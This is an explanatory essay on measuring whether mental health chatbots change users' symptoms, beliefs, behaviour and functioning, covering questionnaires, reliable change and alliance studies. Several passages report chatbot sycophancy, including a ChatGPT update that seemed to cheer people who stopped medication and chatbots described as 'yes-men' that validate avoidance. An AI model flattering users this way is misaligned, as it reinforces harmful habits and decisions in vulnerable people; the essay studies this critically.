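# Measuring whether mental health support chatbots lead users to change, and what that requires

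## What counts as change, and why feeling supported is not enough

A support chatbot is any conversational program that people use for emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, with lessons and exercises from psychotherapy, but people also confide in general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many users feel better after such a conversation. It is much harder to tell whether they have changed in other ways, such as recovering from depression, giving up a false belief or a bad habit, or coping better at work. Researchers need different instruments to measure each of these, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest.

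### From scripts to language models

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out a keyword and turning it into a question. If a user mentioned trouble with their mother, ELIZA would ask them to say more about her. The program understood neither the user's words nor its own, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that users found it comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum.

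Woebot, which many people regard as the first therapy chatbot, appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people examine their thoughts and change the habits that keep them unwell. Woebot was a rule-based chatbot, meaning one that picks its replies from a prepared script or store. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes a conversation that followed a decision tree. Users chose a suggested reply or typed their own, and at certain points software analysed the typed words to select the next branch. Each chat opened with questions about what the user was doing and how they felt, then moved on to a short video or word game about a CBT idea. Chats lasted between ninety seconds and ten minutes.

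A generative chatbot composes each reply afresh instead of drawing on a store of scripted ones. It uses a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, trace the turn towards these systems to the release of the model GPT-3 in 2020. The writers of a script can check every line in advance, but scripted chatbots are stiff. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review of trials, reports that their poor understanding of what users type often gets in the way of a working relationship. Generative chatbots cope far better with long, emotional, muddled messages, but usually nobody has read their replies before the user does.

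Generative chatbots have largely replaced rule-based ones. Woebot's maker announced that it would retire the app on 30 June 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025), and Golden and Aboujaoude read the closure as a sign of uncertain regulation and a preference for generative systems. Wysa, which also began as a rule-based chatbot, now combines generated text with fixed rules. Ash, from the company Slingshot AI, is a newer purpose-built product, and Dartmouth College researchers have tested their own generative chatbot, Therabot, in a randomised trial. Other chatbots don't fit neatly into either the purpose-built or the general group. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes Character.AI, an entertainment platform where users create characters, including therapists, for others to talk to. One such character, "Licensed CBT Therapist", has reportedly had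 nearly 20 million chats.

These products differ so much that "chatbots help with depression" is too vague a claim to test. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, argue that findings from bounded, purpose-built programs do not extend to general assistants, which were not designed or validated for mental health care. That seems right, and it matters a good deal because general assistants account for most of the use.

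### How many people use them

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among respondents under 30, one in five said so (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, chart, 2026).

Other figures are higher, partly because they count different people. About half of US adults do not use chatbots, so one in ten adults is roughly one in five chatbot users. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study that looked only at adults who use generative AI and also counted coping advice and other help with mental health. Nearly a third of them had used it for such help, as had almost half of those with severe psychological distress. Golden and Aboujaoude warn that such estimates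 vary widely with the sampling method and how researchers define support.

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, so for most of them no parent or doctor could notice whether the advice helped.

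### Five things that may change

Daniel, an invented example, is thirty-four and avoids social events. He turns down dinners, birthdays and drinks after work, and most evenings he tells a general-purpose chatbot about the latest invitation. He writes that he simply prefers solitude. The chatbot replies that plenty of people recharge alone and that he knows himself best. He feels better after every chat.

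If Daniel really prefers solitude, there is nothing to treat and the chatbot is right. But if he dreads these events for days beforehand, used to enjoy company, and expects people to find him dull, he has good reason to like a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety* lists the attractions for socially anxious people: a chatbot is available on demand, does not directly judge them, and lets them control the pace.

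Five things about Daniel might change. His mood during a conversation is how he feels while he is using the app. His symptoms are the problems that recur over weeks, in his case the dread and perhaps poor sleep. His beliefs are what he thinks is true about himself ("I prefer solitude") and other people ("they would find me dull"). His behaviour is what he does, above all whether he ever accepts an invitation. His daily functioning is how well he manages his job and friendships and looks after himself.

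Each of these can change while the other four stay roughly the same. Daniel's mood does so every evening. His symptoms could ease because he has refused so many invitations that they stop coming. He would then have less to dread, and would score better on a questionnaire about the past two weeks. His beliefs could change alone if he realized that he stays at home out of fear, but kept staying at home. His behavior could change alone if a promise to his sister got him to a wedding, where he stood near the door, as frightened as ever and just as sure that he prefers solitude. And his functioning could improve without any change in Daniel if his employer moved online the team meetings he used to miss.

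In real trials, too, different measures can give different results. In the Woebot trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 students with self-reported symptoms to two weeks with the chatbot or to an ebook about depression. Afterwards, the average depression score, on a scale from 0 to 27, was 11.14 in the Woebot group and 13.67 in the ebook group. The effect size was moderate, at 0.44 (the difference between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation). The groups did not differ in anxiety, positive mood or negative mood. The trial was small enough to miss real differences, and far more people dropped out of the ebook group (31% against 9%), so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, the chatbot would have looked more effective if only depression had been measured than if only anxiety had been.

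The gap between symptoms and functioning has better support, from depression research unrelated to chatbots. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Remission of symptoms is not equal to functional recovery*, treat functional recovery as the ultimate goal of treatment and distinguish it from the remission of symptoms. The review *The impact of nursing intervention on the quality of life of patients* reports that between 30% and 50% of people whose depression is in remission still have limitations in daily activities, work or social life.

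Patients count more kinds of change as a good result of therapy than a symptom scale measures. *The relationship between depressive symptoms, general psychopathology, and well‐being* cites studies in which patients named new ways of relating to others, less distress or a change in the behaviour that feeds it, better self-understanding, and self-acceptance. Daniel could make progress in how he relates to others and in understanding himself for some time before his dread eased.

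There may also be a usual order. Howard and colleagues, in *A phase model of psychotherapy outcome* (1993), proposed that patients first feel better in a general way, then lose symptoms, then function better in life, and that progress in each phase makes the next more likely. Later research broadly supports the timing, as *From Resource Activation to Utilization*, a study of telephone therapy for family caregivers, summarises it: well-being tends to change fastest, then symptoms, then relations with other people. (The mirror image holds less well. When patients get worse, a loss of well-being does not reliably come first.)

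On this model, Daniel's evening comfort could be the first phase of change, so a researcher who found only better moods after a week could not conclude that the chatbot had failed. But although the model treats early well-being as necessary for later change, it doesn't treat it as a guarantee. If Daniel is still turning down every invitation a year later, the first phase has not led to the later ones.

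### What a chatbot can do with Daniel's remark

Whether it leads to change presumably depends partly on how the chatbot answers when he says he prefers solitude. Researchers have names for the possible answers, most of them from human therapy.

The working alliance is the bond between helper and client and their agreement on the goals and tasks of their work. Therapists and chatbot researchers measure it by questionnaire. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, for example, Woebot users received the questionnaire within three to five days of registering. Daniel might give his chatbot a high score because he likes it and it goes along with his goal of being left in peace.

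Challenging someone means inviting them to examine a belief, a discrepancy or a habit that may keep the problem going. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), which sorts therapists' turns into ten kinds, gives the example of asking what evidence supports an idea and what counts against it. A chatbot could remind Daniel that he once called a friend's birthday the best night of his year, and ask how that fits with preferring to be alone.

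Confrontation is harsher. In motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are in two minds about changing, it specifically means arguing with, warning or directing a person against their stated position, such as by telling Daniel that he is fooling himself and must go out on Friday. Some other writers use the word for any direct challenge, so a study of "confrontation" may be about something much milder.

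Capitulation is the opposite failure, in which the helper drops the goal of change to keep the person comfortable. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) contrasts a confronting counsellor, who keeps the goal but overrides the client, with a capitulating one, who stays warm but loses direction. In its account, good practice avoids both by acknowledging what the client feels while keeping the possibility of change open. The definition of capitulation fits Daniel awkwardly. Clients in motivational interviewing have come to consider a change, but he has come for company, so the chatbot has no goal of change to drop.

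Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support, can occur without such a goal. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it was sycophantic. Axios' *AI sycophancy* describes replies that seemed to cheer on people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Researchers have since begun to test how agreeable chatbots affect people's judgement and conduct.

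Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that is hard to give up or that displaces the person's other relationships and ways of coping. Frequent use alone is not dependence, as *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety* also notes. Daniel could chat every night and still be able to skip a week without trouble. It would be more worrying if the chats replaced his phone calls to his sister.

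### Why the easiest numbers mislead

Comfort, satisfaction and continued use are easy to record. An app can ask for a mood rating before and after each chat and a star rating at the end, and its servers log every return visit. Suppose that after three months Daniel has opened the chatbot eighty times, his mood has risen nearly every time, and he has given it five stars. He has also declined all eleven of the invitations he received. A man who was steadily getting over his fear could have left the same ratings and log, so you couldn't tell from these records which of the two was improving.

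The comfort may even help to keep the avoidance going. Refusing an invitation brings quick relief, which rewards the refusal, and the person never gets evidence against the fear. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* proposes that chatbots can become part of this loop, because when certainty or validation from another party ends a person's distress, the person learns to seek it again. The argument concerns obsessive–compulsive and related disorders, so applying it to social avoidance is an inference, though a natural one. If the inference holds, feeling better after each chat would be part of why Daniel keeps avoiding social situations. A chatbot that asked him about that birthday might get a lower rating that night but do him more good.

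Surveys find high satisfaction. In the study by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called the advice somewhat or very helpful. This is useful evidence of what they thought of the advice, but it doesn't show whether they followed it or were any better a month later.

Continued use is not a reliable sign of change either. Vecchione and colleagues used interviews, focus groups and, for some participants, a four-week diary to study 18 people in the United States who already turned to general chatbots for support at least once a week. Several described the chatbot as a "yes-man". One felt that it enabled her overthinking, and another wished it would "fight with me a little bit more". Many kept using it anyway because it was free or cheap and available at night, and because they had nobody else to ask. The researchers conclude that continued use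 is not evidence of trust. A sample of 18 cannot show how common this is, but it does show that some people return to a chatbot for reasons other than benefit.

### Relief as an aim in its own right

A fair objection is that relief and company are worth having in themselves. Nobody demands that a phone call to a friend reduce symptoms, and Daniel never asked anyone to change him. The same participants said they felt heard without judgement, found words for what they felt, and were less lonely. One had given up on therapy because they couldn't afford the $200 fee.

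The reply answers anyone who thinks comfort has no value, but it does not justify a company or researcher measuring comfort and reporting it as treatment. Researchers therefore have to state beforehand which aim they are testing. If the aim is to relieve loneliness, Daniel's mood ratings are the right kind of evidence, though someone should still check that he has not stopped phoning his sister. If the aim is to treat his fear of company, the ratings are not relevant, and researchers have to find out whether he went to the dinner.

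## Outcome measures and what a changed score shows

Researchers in chatbot trials usually give people a questionnaire about their symptoms before and after they use the chatbot, so a typical trial would not record whether Daniel went to the dinner. Much of what we know about the benefits of chatbots comes from two of these questionnaires, which have sixteen questions between them. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 randomised trials that measured depression or anxiety. Of these, 23 used the PHQ-9, which measures depression, and 21 used the GAD-7, which measures anxiety.

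### Two short questionnaires

*The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) describes a questionnaire with one item for each symptom in the American diagnostic manual's definition of depression: loss of interest, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feeling a failure, poor concentration, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. People rate how often each has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The researchers chose these thresholds partly because they were easy for doctors to remember.

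To check the scores, mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone without having seen their results. Of those with major depression, 88% had scored 10 or more, and of those without it, 88% had scored below 10. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a later analysis of 44,503 people that put both figures at 85%. But major depression was uncommon among these patients, so many of those with high scores did not have it. Of the 103 who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had neither. A score of 12 therefore shows that someone reports a fair number of symptoms, but an interview is needed to find out why.

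The GAD-7 works the same way. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) tested thirteen items and kept the seven that correlated best with the total score, including nervousness, uncontrollable worry, trouble relaxing and irritability. Totals run from 0 to 21, with mild, moderate and severe anxiety starting at 5, 10 and 15. A cut-off of 10 correctly identified 89% of patients with generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent worry about many things, and 82% of those without it. The English health service uses a cut-off of 8, according to NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018).

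Neither form suits Daniel well. The GAD-7 has no item about fearing or avoiding social situations, and NHS England warns that many people disabled by social anxiety score below its threshold because they avoid what they fear. NHS England therefore recommends adding the Social Phobia Inventory, a scale for social anxiety like his.

The scores are also a poor measure of daily functioning. Both forms end with a question about how difficult the symptoms have made work, home life and getting along with people, but the answer does not count towards the total. PHQ-9 scores correlated at only 0.39 with the number of days on which symptoms had kept patients from their usual activities, and GAD-7 scores at 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores shared only about 15% and 7% of their variation with the number of days. English services therefore use a separate questionnaire for functioning,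 the Work and Social Adjustment Scale.

### How big a change has to be

If Daniel's PHQ-9 score falls from 12 to 8, he might well notice the difference. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) followed 400 British patients who had reported depression to their family doctor in the past year. Every two weeks the patients filled in the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 and said whether they felt better, the same or worse. Those with moderate symptoms were more likely to answer "better" than "the same" once their score had fallen by 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 or 1.5 on the GAD-7. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* gives a similar figure of about two points on either scale, though in more than a quarter of cases the score didn't match the patient's own judgment.

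Researchers often require a larger change. *Digital mental health interventions as stand-alone vs. augmented treatment as usual*, for example, uses a threshold of 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7 for a change that matters to patients. Daniel's 4-point change would fall just short of the PHQ-9 threshold.

The fall in his score could also be measurement error. Someone whose state hasn't changed may tick "several days" on Monday and "more than half the days" on Wednesday. The usual test for this gives the smallest change in one person's score that error alone would rarely produce. Jacobson and Truax (1991) set it out in *Clinical Significance*, and *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)* traces it to a 1984 paper and a 1986 correction.

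It starts from the scale's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest, 1 − reliability, is error. If the scores have a standard deviation SD, the typical error in a single score is SD × √(1 − reliability). A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. The variances of independent errors add up, so the typical error in the difference is √2 times as large. If nothing has really changed, 95% of differences will lie within 1.96 times that amount, which gives:

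smallest reliable difference = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

Kroenke and colleagues found that PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 among people without depression and 6.1 among those with major depression, so 5 is a reasonable value to use. They put the reliability at 0.84. The error in one score is then 5 × √(1 − 0.84), or 2 points, and the threshold for a change between two scores is 1.96 × √2 × 2, or about 5.5. Since people score in whole points, Daniel would need a fall of 6, which is also the threshold that NHS England uses. His fall of 4 is too small to rule out measurement error.

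The threshold depends on which numbers go into the formula. Spitzer and colleagues gave two reliability figures for the GAD-7: 0.83 for agreement between two occasions up to a week apart, and 0.92 for how well the seven items agree with one another. With a standard deviation of 4.8, the first gives a threshold of 5.5 points and the second gives 3.8. NHS England uses 4, while *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* uses 5. The PHQ-9 threshold also varies. *A Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Internet-Delivered Intervention for Depressive Symptoms* uses 3.97, calculated from the trial's own participants. Daniel would have "reliably improved" in that trial but not in an English clinic. The shares of people who reliably improved in two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same threshold.

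A low starting score also limits how much improvement a scale can show. If someone starts at 5 on the PHQ-9, their score cannot fall by 6 points, however much a chatbot helps them. This matters because many people use chatbots for mild distress.

Jacobson and Truax count a person as recovered only if the change is reliable and the final score is closer to those of healthy people than to those of patients. A man whose score fell from 24 to 14 would have changed reliably but still be moderately depressed. Daniel's score has crossed the usual cut-off of 10, but the change could be due to chance.

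A small difference between group averages can be real even when the same change in one person would be too small to be reliable, because errors largely cancel out in an average. In the Woebot trial, the chatbot group ended about 2.5 points below the ebook group on the PHQ-9. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 5, a gap of only 1.4 points would be statistically significant. But an average doesn't show who benefited. A 2.5-point average difference could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that a quarter of the group improved by ten points and the rest not at all. A large effect size doesn't guarantee a worthwhile benefit either. Jacobson and Truax give the example of an obesity treatment that takes two pounds off nearly everyone. The effect size is large because people's results barely vary, but the patients are still obese.

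### Why scores improve without treatment

Even if Daniel's score had fallen by ten points, the chatbot might not have caused any of the drop. People tend to look for help, and to qualify for trials, when their scores are unusually high. Part of such a score is typically due to measurement error or a bad fortnight, so the next score is likely to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

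A rough calculation gives the size of regression to the mean. To estimate a person's true score, Jacobson and Truax multiply the observed score by the reliability and add the group's average multiplied by (1 − reliability). Patients in the PHQ-9 study averaged about 5, so for a patient who scored 15, the estimate is 0.84 × 15 + 0.16 × 5, or 13.4. If that patient filled in the form again with nothing changed, the best guess would be a fall of 1.6 points. That is nearly as much as moderately ill patients in Kounali and colleagues' study needed before they said they felt better. Over several weeks the fall may be larger, because moods also recover from their worst. In Kounali and colleagues' study, scores fell somewhat even among patients who said they felt the same.

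Depression also often lifts on its own. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies* cites a meta-analysis of people on waiting lists, whose symptoms fell by 10–15% within 2 to 20 weeks. About a fifth of them recovered. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* cites recovery without treatment in 23% of cases within three months and 32% within six. In the trial of the culturally adapted treatment, 32% of people on the waiting list reliably improved, compared with 76% of those who received the online therapy. Without the waiting list, the researchers could not have known how much of that 76% to credit to the therapy.

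A randomised comparison group controls for regression to the mean and natural recovery, because both groups should experience them equally. Sohn and colleagues suggest that regression may partly explain why chatbots seemed to help people with worse symptoms more, though it would explain a fall in scores within one group better than a difference between two. Randomisation controls much less well for expectation. People often feel better because they believe a treatment works, and people on a waiting list may expect to stay unwell. One meta-analysis, cited in *Not just spontaneous remission*, attributed 35% of the improvement in depression to spontaneous recovery and another 24% to placebo effects. A treatment's apparent effect therefore depends partly on what it is compared with. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes a review in which treatments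 looked most effective against waiting lists or usual care, and least effective against other active treatments.

The wish to please is a separate problem because it changes what people report without changing how they feel. Someone who has had a month's free use of a likeable app may report a symptom as milder than it is out of politeness. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, most often because of how researchers measured the outcome. Participants rated their own symptoms and generally knew whether they had the chatbot.

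Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing one chatbot with another. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three versions of a therapy chatbot for eight days, without telling them which version they had. One version led users through the stages of a therapy, another offered the same exercises without enforcing an order, and the third was a general model with no therapy content. Users found the staged version more natural, but their ratings of trust, perceived empathy and satisfaction did not differ reliably between the three. The researchers measured only users' impressions, so the study cannot show whether anyone's symptoms changed, but its design would suit a trial that measures symptoms with the PHQ-9.

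Politeness may matter more when the chatbot itself asks the questions. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. People answered inside the app, and the first questionnaire became available only at the end of the first session. By then a good conversation could already have improved the "before" scores, which would make later improvement look smaller. If an app asked for the final scores straight after a comforting chat, improvement could instead look larger. A generative chatbot might also reword the items, and then the accuracy figures for the original wording would no longer apply. NHS England wants patients to fill in feedback forms confidentially so that they answer honestly. For the same reason, a chatbot trial should have someone outside the conversation send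 a fixed form on a fixed date.

People who leave a study tend to have done worse than those who stay. In *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Nationwide Routine Care*, 63% of the patients who finished the programme reliably improved, compared with 22% of those who left early and 48% of everyone who started. Reporting only on the finishers would have overstated the success rate by 15 percentage points. English services once had this problem because they measured patients only at the start and end of therapy. They now measure them at every session, so they nearly always have a last score to use, and they have results for 98.5% of treated patients. Chatbot studies could do the same, though they would still have little data on a person who deletes the app on the second day.

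### Measuring what people do

The most direct way to find out whether Daniel has stopped avoiding people is to have him write down what he does each day. Therapists use these activity diaries in behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people plan rewarding activities and carry them out. A diary would show the declined dinner that the PHQ-9 misses. But there is no standard way to score one, people often fill in several days from memory, and keeping a diary can change what they do. A diary is also easy to pad. If a chatbot encourages Daniel to log one small achievement a day, he will log more entries whether or not he sees anyone.

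Activity questionnaires are easier to compare than diaries. The Behavioral Activation for Depression Scale has 25 items about what people did and avoided in the past week. Researchers have tested it on students, community samples and patients, so its statistical properties are much better known than those of a diary. It still relies on self-report, and its scores overlap with those for depression. A chatbot that teaches behavioural activation also teaches users which answers count as progress, so they may describe their week differently before their behaviour changes.

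Van Swearingen and colleagues used a single item, the number of days in the past week a person had left home. The average rose from 4.83 to 5.10 over four weeks, without a comparison group. The question is quick to answer, hard to misunderstand, and would identify someone who had become housebound. But it would miss Daniel if he goes to an office from Monday to Friday, because he would score 5, about the average at the end of the study, even if he speaks to nobody after work.

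Researchers can measure some of this without asking users questions. With permission, they can use a phone's location and motion sensors to estimate how much time people spend at home, how many places they visit and how regularly they sleep. This avoids errors that arise when people misremember or answer politely. Studies have linked such data to depression scores, but the links are modest and often differ between groups of people, so no sensor reading has a meaning as settled as a PHQ-9 score of 10. Location data can show that someone went to a restaurant, but not whether they talked to anyone. Users have little reason to fake the data, but researchers may mislead themselves by picking, from dozens of possible measures, the one that happened to improve. They can prevent this by naming the measure before the study starts.

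Attendance is a cruder measure but easier to verify. A university can count the classes a student attended, and a clinic can count the appointments a patient kept. For Daniel, a researcher might count the invitations he accepted and ask a friend to confirm them. The researcher would also need to count the invitations he received, since his friends may stop inviting him. Attendance can also rise for reasons unrelated to the treatment, such as a new rule about coming into the office.

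When the aim is to give up a substance, researchers can use physical tests to check whether people have stopped. Smokers have more carbon monoxide in their breath, and nicotine leaves a by-product, cotinine, in saliva and urine. These are the best validated behavioural measures because they do not depend on what the person says. But a breath test covers only roughly the past day, so a smoker who knows the test date can pass by abstaining the night before. Cotinine lasts for several days, but nicotine patches produce it too. Testing on unannounced dates makes cheating harder. One of the trials in Sohn and colleagues' review tested a version of Woebot for people with substance problems, and such checks make sense for that sort of product.

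### Measuring what people believe

The simplest measure of belief is a rating of conviction. Daniel could say, from 0 to 100, how sure he is that people would find him dull. Therapists often take such a rating before and after they examine a thought with a patient. It measures the specific belief that keeps him at home, which no general symptom scale does. However, because each statement is specific to one person, the rating usually has no reliability figure, so reliable change can't be calculated. The rating is also easy to influence. After a chatbot has argued for half an hour that he is good company, Daniel may give a lower number to be polite. Asking him again a week later would help. So would asking him to make a prediction, such as how many people will talk to him at Friday's dinner, and then checking it.

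Unlike a drop in a symptom score, a drop in a conviction rating is not in itself an improvement. If people really do find Daniel dull, a chatbot that talked him out of that belief would have made his view of himself less accurate. Researchers have to decide in advance which beliefs are false or harmful, and on what evidence.

The Dysfunctional Attitude Scale avoids some of this by measuring how strongly people hold general rules that cognitive therapists think make them vulnerable to depression, such as the idea that a person's worth depends on others' approval. In its common form, people rate 40 statements from 1 to 7. Researchers have used it for decades, and people's answers are consistent across its items. It can detect rigid attitudes in someone who is not currently depressed. But scores tend to fall when depression lifts, including after drug treatment, so a lower score does not prove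 that a conversation changed anyone's mind. The healthy answer to many items is also fairly obvious, particularly to someone who has just used a CBT chatbot for a month.

Beliefs can also get worse. A sycophantic chatbot might inflate people's opinion of themselves, so Van Swearingen and colleagues asked users how far they agreed that "I have special abilities that others do not". The average barely changed. That is mildly reassuring about Ash's users as a group, but an average can stay the same while a few people become grandiose and others become more modest. Because this harm may be rare and serious, counting the people whose ratings rose sharply would be more useful, as would using the longer scale from which the item comes. People who hold a grandiose belief may also not report it, because they see nothing wrong with it.

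Readiness to change lies between belief and behaviour. In motivational interviewing, counsellors often ask people to mark on a ruler from 0 to 10 how important a change is to them, how confident they are of making it and how ready they feel. Longer questionnaires sort people into stages, from not considering a change to keeping one up. These measures can detect changes that a symptom scale would miss or record as a setback. If Daniel began to suspect that he stays at home out of fear, he might feel worse for a while, and his readiness and GAD-7 score would both rise.

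Readiness predicts later behaviour only modestly, and people can easily say they are ready. A chatbot could record high readiness scores by prompting users to make a promise at the end of each session. A rise in Daniel's score from 3 to 7 would be stronger evidence of change if the researcher had also arranged to ask him, six weeks later, which invitations he had accepted.

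## Alliance measures and whether they carry over to software

It takes weeks to find out whether Daniel is accepting more invitations, but a company can ask him within days how well he and its chatbot work together. Therapists have asked patients this for decades because patients who report a good working alliance tend to recover better. The makers of Woebot and Wysa have reported that their users' questionnaire answers resemble those of patients with human therapists. That would be encouraging if a good alliance causes recovery and the questionnaire measures the same thing when the helper is a program, but neither is certain.

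### Goals, tasks and bond

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Edward Bordin argued that every kind of therapy depends on collaboration, and he divided the alliance into goals, tasks and bond. Goals are what should change, and tasks are what the client and therapist will do to change it, such as keeping a diary of anxious thoughts. The bond includes trust and liking. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) explains that Bordin expected different therapies to make different demands on the relationship. A therapist who wants a man with a fear of crowds to ride a packed train needs his firm agreement on that task, while a therapist who mainly listens may depend more on the bond.

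The WAI-SR, the short revised version of the Working Alliance Inventory, has twelve statements, four each on goals, tasks and bond, which clients rate from 1 to 5. In chatbot studies, researchers replace "therapist" with the product's name. One goal statement is "Woebot and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals". One task statement is that the work with Woebot gives the user new ways of looking at their problem. One bond statement is "I believe Woebot likes me". The average of each set of four gives a subscale score, and the average of all twelve gives the total.

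Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 alliance questionnaires in the studies they reviewed, and scores on the four best-known ones share less than half of their variation. What researchers measure as "alliance" therefore depends partly on which questionnaire they choose.

### The link with recovery in human therapy

The 2018 review by Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies with about 30,000 patients. It found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, so alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in how well patients do. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance. The link is too weak to predict what will happen to one person, but it is consistent. An earlier review in 2011 found the same correlation, and the link did not differ reliably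 between CBT, psychodynamic therapy and other approaches.

Alliance also correlated with outcome in remote therapy, at 0.275 across 23 groups of patients treated by internet, phone or video. Most of these patients were taking online CBT courses, and none was using a chatbot. Such courses often include messages from a therapist, so the result doesn't show that alliance matters when no person is involved.

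When patients rated the alliance in the first five sessions, its correlation with outcome was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcome. When they rated it near the end of therapy, the correlation was 0.30. One reason is that measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly. Another is that by the end, patients know whether they have recovered, and those who have recovered have good reason to think well of the therapist.

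Researchers disagree about whether alliance causes improvement or follows from it. Zilcha-Mano (2017), in *Is the Alliance Really Therapeutic?*, describes three positions. Some researchers think a good alliance is therapeutic in itself. Others see it as a condition that lets the techniques work. Others again think it is a by-product, because people warm to a therapist once they start to feel better. For years, all three groups cited the same correlation between alliance and improvement as support.

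Some evidence counts against the by-product view. In 66 of the studies in the 2018 review, researchers also adjusted the correlation for factors such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they had already improved. It fell only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance. *Working alliance predicts psychotherapy outcome even while controlling for prior symptom improvement* (2013), a large study of therapy in primary care, reached the conclusion in its title. Early improvement therefore probably doesn't explain the whole link. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and an unmeasured trait such as a hopeful temperament could produce both a high alliance rating and a good recovery.

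Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, concluded that nobody had yet shown alliance, or any other ingredient of therapy, to cause recovery by the standards they set. In Metapsy's *Is the therapeutic alliance the most important part of therapy?*, a summary for patients, Cuijpers reaches the same conclusion and advises therapists to attend to both the relationship and the techniques. So even if a chatbot truly matched human therapists on alliance, that alliance might not help its users recover.

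### The Woebot and Wysa studies

*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* covers people who signed up for Woebot over about six months in 2019 and 2020. Of 177,212 eligible users, 36,070 completed the WAI-SR and a two-question depression screen within five days of first using the app. Their average scores were 3.36 overall, 3.84 for bond, 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks. The researchers described the bond score as comparable to published averages of 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT. Users with the most depressive symptoms still averaged 3.78 for bond.

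For *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) invited 67,215 new users to complete an alliance questionnaire in December 2021. They analysed answers from the 1,205 who completed it and had symptoms of anxiety or depression. The average total score was 3.64 and the bond score was 3.98. Three days later, 226 of these people answered again, and their average total was 3.75.

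| | Woebot | Wysa, first rating | Wysa, three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36,070 | 1,205 | 226 |
| Bond | 3.84 | 3.98 | 4.05 |
| Goals | 3.25 | 3.62 | 3.70 |
| Tasks | 2.99 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Total | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.75 |

The samples are large but heavily self-selected. The Woebot results include only one in five eligible users, and people who had deleted the app by the third day could not answer. People who like a program are more likely to stay and answer its questions. Nobody knows how the missing four-fifths would have rated the bond, but if they had given it a neutral 3, the average for everyone would have been about 3.2, below the 3.45 that the researchers count as high. Selection could also explain the rise in Wysa's scores, which was not statistically significant. Beatty and colleagues compared 1,205 people with the 226 who were still willing to answer, and those 226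 may have been keener from the start.

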